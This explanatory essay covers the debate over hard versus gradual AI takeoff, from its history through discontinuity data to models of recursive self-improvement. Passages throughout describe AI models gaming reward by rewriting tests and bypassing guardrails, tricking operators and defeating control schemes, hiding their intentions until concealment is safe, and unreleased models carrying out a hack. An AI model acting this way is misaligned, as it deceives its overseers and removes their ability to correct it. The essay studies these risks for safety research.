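# Hard takeoff or gradual growth in AI capability, and the case for a secure test before deployment

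## Why the speed of AI progress matters for safety

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, too abrupt for people to learn and respond along the way. Under gradual growth, AI keeps improving, possibly very fast, but each system is only somewhat stronger than the last. People who expect one or the other may well agree about where AI will end up, but they disagree about how many intermediate systems there will be and how long anyone will have to study each one.

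The speed of AI progress matters for safety because engineers mostly make things safe by using them and seeing what goes wrong. Suppose a company's next model is slightly better than its present one at finding weaknesses in software, but has a hidden habit of going beyond its instructions. The fault will probably show up in use, the damage will be about the size that people already know how to handle, and the company can correct the fault before it builds the next model. If the next model is vastly better instead, the same habit may first come to light as a break-in that nobody can stop, and there may be no chance to apply the lesson to a later model.

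A jump in capability can also make existing safeguards useless. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios journalist Mills (2026) quoted a researcher who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher said that many of the present schemes for controlling models stop working at that point. If so, years of experience with weaker models might be of little use after a jump, when it is most needed.

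Gradual and abrupt takeoffs call for different preparations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, compares them. If growth is gradual, everyone will notice that something enormous is happening before it becomes catastrophic. Researchers can test AIs slightly below human level, governments can get involved, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. The drawback is that many companies and states will be competing, and no single party will be able to steer. If the rise is abrupt, the conventional wisdom will still be that powerful AI is decades away when it arrives, and researchers will need to have worked out how to make it safe beforehand, without trial and error. The advantage is that one team will have complete control, and if it is wise, it can act well without having to persuade anyone. So the slower the takeoff someone expects,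 the more sense it makes to work on institutions and policy rather than on perfecting the technical answer ahead of time.

Relying on early warnings is riskier than preparing for a sudden jump in AI capability. If the warnings never come, there may be no second attempt, whereas unneeded preparation wastes some effort. This is a reason to take hard takeoff seriously even if its probability is modest, though it does not show that preparing without warnings would work.

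Safety depends on the time between steps in AI capability as well as their size, because even small steps can be unsafe if they come faster than anyone can study them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want monitoring that can detect a sudden break from a trend as well as project the trend forward.

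### How a model is made and put to work

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which start out random and become useful through pretraining, the first stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make the real text a little more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

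Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average surprisal over all the tokens, so lower is better. If the model gave the right token a probability p, its surprisal at that token is −log₂ p bits. For example, if the text reads "the capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit there, and a model that gave it one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits.

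Pachocki's post of November 2026 gives real figures. As Cotra and Denain describe it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held back from their training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A short summary of the announcement by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), reports that a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

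Those numbers don't show which abilities a model will have. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard-takeoff view, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pretraining loss also misses much of AI's progress. The same blog post notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. Nearly all of that improvement came from later training and from getting models to reason at length before answering.

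Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, describes a model pretrained with about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for roughly half a million dollars. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Magic's model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. Magic's algorithms were therefore about fifty times as efficient, and the two models had roughly equal effective compute.

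AI can progress faster through better algorithms than through more hardware. New chips and data centres take years to build and are hard to hide. A better algorithm can multiply what all existing chips can do at once, and outsiders may hear of it only when the company that developed it chooses to tell them.

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in this order, and designed the reinforcement learning stage to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. It aimed for log-linear gains, meaning roughly that each equal rise in performance requires multiplying the total amount of training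 by the same factor.

Much of the safety problem also starts with reward, which is only a stand-in for what developers want. Mills explains that more capable models get better at gaming it, even bypassing safety guardrails if cheating brings a higher score. For example, a programming model that is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to rewrite the tests. Rewriting the tests is a simple case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a weak model, this is a nuisance that developers will probably catch. The worry about hard takeoff is largely that a model with the same defect will be strong enough to hide it.

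During training, developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints. These let a company restart after a failure, test the unfinished model, and compare it with its earlier states. Checkpoints complicate the idea of a jump in capability, because customers may see a large gap between one product and the next while the company has a series of intermediate versions, which it may or may not study.

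Safety tests may begin on the checkpoints and continue on the finished model. Testers ask the model for dangerous help, put it in simulated jobs where it could gain by misbehaving, and read the reasoning it writes before it acts. The company's staff then start using it for programming, research or whatever else it does well. Public release tends to come last, often in stages. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its 2026 models, offered the model to some organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days.

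### What "before deployment" can mean

Many safety proposals say that a company should test a model before deployment, but "before deployment" is ambiguous. Deployment means putting a model to real work, and a company can do that internally months before the public sees it. The phrase could therefore mean before staff start to rely on the model, or only before customers get it.

By late 2026 the gap between those two moments was large. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.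 Unreleased models were also responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Some people in and around the two companies have suggested keeping the strongest future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some risks, such as criminals using the model, but much less from a misaligned model, which can do damage from wherever it runs. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company says its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

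Probably the most important reason to care about internal use, where speed is concerned, is that companies can use unreleased models for AI research. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI is accelerating AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities, and they think the companies are best placed to track it. If a hard takeoff ever happened, it could well start with an unreleased model helping to build its successor. A test done after months of such work, but before public release, would technically satisfy many safety proposals and miss the period that mattered most.

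### Where the dispute came from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, sets out the core argument. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". He added the proviso that the first machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

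The modern debate began in late 2008 with a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought an AI near human level could far surpass it within hours to a few years. The economist Robin Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades. His favourite cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team invented the mouse but then lost most of its funding.

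*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to many more readers. Bostrom judged that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

Within two years the idea was shaping decisions at OpenAI, which was founded in late 2015 with a promise of openness. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's backers, that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He included a link to a blog post that made the case. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces Sutskever's reply from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against the company.

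Sutskever argued in an email that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which will then take off. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". When OpenAI (2024) publicly responded to the lawsuit, it quoted the lines about becoming less open as evidence that Musk had agreed. The email does not show that Sutskever expected a hard takeoff, only that he considered the possibility of one a reason for secrecy.

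Two years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and those will already transform the world. He called this a "slow takeoff", although the growth he had in mind was very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

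For most of this history, neither side had anything to experiment on, so both argued by analogy with chimpanzees, steam engines and the atomic bomb. Companies can now train models much more capable than those in use. This has prompted a proposal for a secure test, in which a company would build such a model under restricted access and study it before anyone uses it, inside or outside the company. Judging the proposal requires answering three questions: what exactly the hard-takeoff hypothesis is and how it differs from growth that is merely very fast, whether a secure test could check it, and whether running the test would do more harm than good.

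## What hard takeoff claims, and how it differs from fast continuous growth

People who argue about hard takeoff are often arguing about three different things. The first is speed, meaning how long AI takes to get from roughly human-level to far superhuman. The second is continuity, meaning whether capability jumps at some point in a way the earlier trend gave no reason to expect. The third is concentration, meaning whether one project ends up far ahead of everybody else.

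*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's summary of his own position, in which he predicts a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours rather than years, and he expected the resulting AI to be far smarter than anything else around. His summary covers speed and concentration but not whether the growth would be continuous, although most of his reasons for expecting such a rise are reasons to expect a sudden jump.

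### Speed, continuity and concentration

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. On that scale, many believers in "slow takeoff" expect a moderate one. Christiano thought the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI would probably last years. The post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

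Continuity can fail in two ways. A new model might be ten years ahead of the trend, after which progress continues at its old pace. Or progress might suddenly become several times faster, even though no single model is startling. A change of pace is easier to miss at first, but it probably matters more in the long run.

Concentration depends on how well a leader can keep its advantage. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky listed factors that affect this. A winner pulls further ahead if earlier wins help it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Rivals stay closer if information leaks, if they share standards, or if they need supplies from one another. Yudkowsky added how quickly a competitor can use its output as input to its next round of work. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth,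 whereas farming and industry had many winners. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

A major new algorithm that leaked within a week would cause a step without concentration, because every large company would use it. Growth can also be concentrated without a step. A company with a steady one-year lead is barely ahead when a year brings small improvements, but it may be unbeatable when a year brings as much progress as the previous thirty. People's chance to learn along the way depends mostly on speed and continuity, while concentration mainly affects who is in control and whether anyone could stop a project that went wrong.

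### Christiano's test

Christiano turned his view into a prediction that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Astral Codex Ten notes that world output currently takes about 25 years to double, which is a little under 3% a year. So Christiano expects an extraordinary economic boom before output doubles in a single year. People can check this prediction without agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

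One problem with measuring takeoff by output is that AI may be a small part of the economy until very late, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and its contribution grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output, starting at 100, is then 112 after one year, 205 after two and 1,108 after three. The first one-year doubling begins early in the second year, with no four-year doubling before it. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI's contribution grew smoothly and exponentially.

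Yudkowsky distrusts economic output as a measure for other reasons. In an online debate about the test (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He argued that useful AI has to wait for permission. People can already design a vaccine in a day and then spend months on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little.

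He also thought that a misaligned AI might hold back until it was very certain it could hide the full meaning of its actions from its operators. An AI that can hide only 95% of that meaning won't act against them, because it would get caught. A slight improvement in its ability to conceal can therefore change its behaviour completely.

Both men can accept the test as a statement of their disagreement. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the one-year doubling. The test is much less useful as a warning, because if Yudkowsky is right, the output figures will look ordinary until everyone is dead.

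### Soon and sudden are different claims

People with short timelines expect human-level AI soon, but they don't necessarily expect it to arrive suddenly. Someone could think that AI is a century away and will then take off in a week, or that it will arrive within five years through steady progress. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by a research group that studies how AI may develop, records Hanson's view that human-level AI was at least a century away and that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to bring it without much warning. His estimate of a century now looks far too long, but that isn't evidence that he was wrong about how lumpy progress would be.

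Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, since weaker systems will transform the world before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was treating the arrival date of superintelligence as fixed. The two sides also disagree about that date, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to be further in the future.

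The claims do constrain each other once someone names a year. If the first one-year doubling of output starts in 2030, a slow takeoff by Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling to have finished by then, so that doubling must have begun by 2026. Growth is still ordinary today, so anyone who expects AI to be doubling the economy every year within three or four years must also predict a fast takeoff by this test, however smoothly the technology improves.

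### Hyperbolas, chimpanzees, bombs and Go

Growth can be continuous and still leave very little time. A quantity grows hyperbolically if it is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date. It doubles each time the remaining time halves. With eight years left, the next doubling takes four years, the one after it two years, then one year, then six months. This counts as slow under Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts. The curve has no steps, but it fits infinitely many doublings into those eight years, so in practice growth must stop following it before T. Christiano described AI as another, faster stretch of the hyperbolic growth that the world economy has already been going through.

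Human evolution is harder to classify. Astral Codex Ten reports that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first quadrupling produced a somewhat cleverer animal, and the second led to mathematics and spaceships, so the results jumped enormously even though the number of neurons did not. In a deliberately forced comparison, the blog matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans equivalent to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so AI that developed this way would fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

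Nuclear weapons look like the clearest jump in the history of technology, at least when explosives are compared by weight. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and the first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as effective. By cost there may have been no jump, since early bombs weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives of equal power. A critic in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people pick the cost measure to fit a narrative, and thinks it matters more that physics allows an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as a chemical one. The critic seems right if the question is how much damage a single aircraft can do to a city, though cost would be the better measure for a finance ministry.

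Go programs are the closest of these cases to modern AI. Yudkowsky stresses that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained only a small amount of new technology and still broke the trend. However, Go programs had already reached good amateur level by 2012. DeepMind estimated that an early version of AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger (a stone is the unit of handicap), with one of those stones coming from more computing power during play. The best humans were only a stone or two stronger than that version. AlphaGo's success may have been shocking partly because the range from strong amateur to world champion is narrow, so a program that is improving fast crosses it quickly. Chess programs improved so steadily that Grace finds a point four years ahead of the trend eye-catching.

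Even when a change is abrupt, one can nearly always find something that changed smoothly. Yudkowsky observes that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical and produced hardly any power. "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways," he wrote. The trends that matter for safety are in the capabilities people have to keep up with, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or to do AI research.

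### Why AI might make a step

Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's point that a slightly worse version of powerful AI will come first, at least in some sense, but denies that it will have almost as much impact. He argues that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of its value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples come from markets where success leads to more success, so they may be better evidence about popularity than about what the earlier technology could do. They do show that almost the same technology doesn't always have almost the same impact.

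One argument for hard takeoff is that AI may still lack some key insight, and whoever finds it will leap ahead. Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. Christiano replies by asking why intelligence should depend on a secret ingredient. He thinks that where key insights have mattered, people have almost always found them long before they were needed, or found a weak version first and improved it over many years.

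Hanson thinks that insights on their own achieve little. In his view, Engelbart understood the essentials of modern computer tools, but his team lacked the "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users accumulates. Hanson also said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that people have invented plenty of simple things without causing a jump. So even if intelligence turns out to be simple, a jump would remain unlikely unless there is reason to think that intelligence is exceptionally simple and that exceptionally simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

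Christiano has found the evolutionary precedent the most awkward argument to answer. He replies that natural selection wasn't favouring the abilities that make humans powerful. Chimpanzees had little use for science, so easy improvements in that direction could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When it does, sales jump, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and will take any easy improvement as soon as they see it.

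Yudkowsky grants that AI's path should differ at least somewhat from human evolution. But natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he says, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce them all together. AI research could come across such a change too, and nothing guarantees that shallower methods will have transformed the economy first. AI Impacts suggests that the human advantage may lie less in individual brains than in groups that share innovations through language. I think Christiano's reply removes most of the precedent's value as a forecast, but it doesn't rule out a similar jump in AI.

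The remaining argument is that self-improvement has a threshold. Some systems that try to design better AI will find a few improvements and run out, while others will keep finding more. In his 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that AI would improve gradually only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a narrow target he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that if nobody could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, as Yudkowsky had also said, he couldn't know that the keyhole was small. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a target is a different problem from predicting an exact path.

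Christiano responds that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration will start early and build up. Hanson responds that tools have always helped make better tools, and that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also asks how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined.

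Hanson mostly objects to the idea that gains would be concentrated, while Christiano's reply objects to the idea of a sudden jump. Neither objection shows that capability will rise slowly. The speed depends on how strong the feedback is, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a common way of modelling that feedback confuses two very different kinds of explosive growth.

### How often other technologies jump

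AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology, from building heights to the strength of chess programs. The researchers extrapolated each trend from its past and measured every jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later it reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, which the researchers would record as a discontinuity of 95 years.

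They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the trends, including 39 of a century or more. Many came from trends so noisy or short that the jump might mean little. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that was also clearly out of line with the past: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

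About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so this is more like an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big discontinuities. Its author guesses that a third of those, or 4 in 50, would hold up under closer study, and suspects that even this is too high.

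The results also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically, as warship sizes seemed to be in that period.

Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.7 in other measures. This fits Christiano's idea that progress is smoother in whatever people are really trying to improve. She also found that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, a change of pace coincided with a jump. She cautioned that this was a quick observation, but it suggests that a jump is often the start of faster growth.

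Several jumps came from steady progress that had to cross a threshold before it counted. Early aircraft were about as fast as ocean liners but could fly only a few hundred feet. Their speed kept growing while their range slowly increased to the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rocketry could have foreseen the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. If AI makes a step of this kind, the warning will appear in the abilities that lead up to it, not in a chart of the final result.

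The study gives a reason to start with a low probability of a very large jump in AI, but it is much less reassuring about smaller ones. Neither of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained a jump of ten or more years' progress. But AI now changes so much in a year that a jump of three years' progress could overwhelm the people responsible for safety.

### What each view predicts beforehand

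A test can only help to settle the dispute if the two views predict different results. They differ most clearly on the following points.

| What to look at | Gradual growth | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it doubles in one | May stay near its old trend until the end |
| Weaker AI systems | Transform the world before the strongest systems exist | Have modest effects compared with what follows |
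| Successive models | Each is somewhat better than the last at what developers want | A small change brings a large gain across many abilities |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Grows from slight to substantial | Peters out below some threshold and sustains itself above it |
| The leading project | Has rivals close behind | May pull far ahead |
| Signs of misalignment | Appear early, while people can still learn from them | May be absent, or too mild for people to take seriously |

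Both views make many of the same predictions about the period before a takeoff, so early evidence is hard to use. Yudkowsky also expects precursors. He thinks an AI that partly understands its situation will start avoiding actions its operators would object to, and that the operators will most likely be pleased with its behavior. Years of smooth progress and good behavior are therefore only weak evidence against his view. The evidence that would distinguish the views comes from models close to the supposed threshold.

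Gradual growth may not bring every benefit that people associate with it. *Soft-hard takeoff* accepts that the coming transformation could be obvious well in advance, but doubts that people would necessarily have time to try different approaches to safety. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* goes further and suggests that even resolving the dispute would have relatively few implications for safety work, because Christiano's continuous takeoff is already much faster than any mainstream view. That seems too strong. Some safety methods use a weaker AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, and these could work even in a very fast takeoff if the steps were small, but would probably fail across a large step.

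A company could look for such steps in a laboratory by training a series of increasingly capable models and measuring how much each one adds to AI research. It could not test the effects on world output or how governments would react in this way.

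## The feedback loop that could produce a hard takeoff

How much AI contributes to AI research matters because the research produces better AI, which can then contribute more. This is recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that people define the term very differently. Some count any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, and by that definition it is already happening. Others reserve the term for strong feedback. The dispute about hard takeoff is mostly about an intelligence explosion, in which the feedback is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating.

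I. J. Good thought that such an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it won't if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the improved machine isn't good enough to make up the difference. In a later paper on Good's argument, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better AI gets when its own work goes into improving it. Economists have a simple model of research that reduces this question to comparing two numbers.

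### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research produces technology, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains how recent work adapts it to AI. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. Let E be research effort, for example the number of researchers. Then S rises at the speed

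dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units.

The number λ measures returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate of S, E^λ / S^β. So if β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time S quadruples.

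A company with only human researchers therefore has to keep adding people to maintain its pace. Now suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ exceeds β. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

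| λ−β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 20 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.5 | 8.5 months | 12 months | 37 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. As in hyperbolic growth, all the doublings fit within a limited time, here 20.5 months, including six months for the first doubling. In the last case, progress never stops, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

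This model describes the quantity of AI labour, not how intelligent the AI is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The loop accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and this ratio can be estimated without measuring λ and β separately. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, the model implies that software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If staff doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, λ/β is 1.5, and research done entirely by AI would accelerate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists earlier estimates of this ratio, including 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The margins of error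 for chess and vision include 1, so those estimates are compatible with either outcome.

### When experiments hold researchers back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes two common reasons to expect that something will block such an explosion: new algorithms may become too hard to find, or software progress may depend too heavily on physical resources such as compute.

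The second problem is less serious the more easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight in research, and a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more compute for experiments. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold, because the researchers can mostly make up for the scarce experiments. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double. If σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

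If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. Ideas keep getting harder to find after effort reaches that cap, so growth slows whatever the value of λ. If σ is above 1, the original condition, λ greater than β, eventually applies again. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the condition is that half of λ exceeds β.

Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu (2025) got two incompatible estimates of σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* When they treated all research compute as the input, they estimated 2.58, which would mean that researchers can replace compute quite easily. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, they estimated −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is effectively zero.

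A hard takeoff depends mainly on whether small experiments show what will work on large models. If they do, AI researchers can run thousands of small tests, and better software will reduce the computing power each one needs. If a new method has to be tried at full scale, each test will occupy a large share of the company's chips, and most of the extra researchers will be waiting for chips to become available.

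AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates a limit on this advantage. In the model, an agent has some chance of recognising the best available hypothesis and otherwise picks one at random. An agent that always recognises it will succeed at most ten times as often as one that recognises it a tenth of the time. If half of all hypotheses are productive, it will succeed only 1.8 times as often, because random picks often succeed too. Each test takes the same time for both agents.

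The limit of ten assumes that the weaker agent is already fairly good, and it would be much higher against a worse one. So better judgement could still matter a lot, though Luuk's model shows that even the best judgement can't shorten the experiment itself.

### Two kinds of improvement

The standard model implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing a task better with the same computing power counts as greater efficiency.

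Self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output to at most about six times what people could do alone, even if it were infinitely fast. If it could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without running any more AI researchers.

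Tadepalli expresses both conditions as rates of return on research, which must exceed 1. He estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the loop.

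He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. He uses 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work it could not yet do. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

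All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

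The rate of efficiency progress matters most because its central estimate lies almost exactly on the threshold. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency progress, 85% of the fastest fifth led to an explosion and none of the slowest fifth did.

Published estimates of efficiency progress also differ by more than tenfold. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of falling prices for running AI models, which suggests that the computing needed for a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. Two studies of training efficiency give slightly slower rates. A fourth study compared older designs retrained with and without particular innovations. It found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit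 depends on the scale of training, and that the other gains came to only about 2.6-fold over the whole period.

That low estimate may deserve more than the one-sixth weight Tadepalli gives it. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from ever larger training runs, and that part would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. If only the gains that don't depend on scale counted, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

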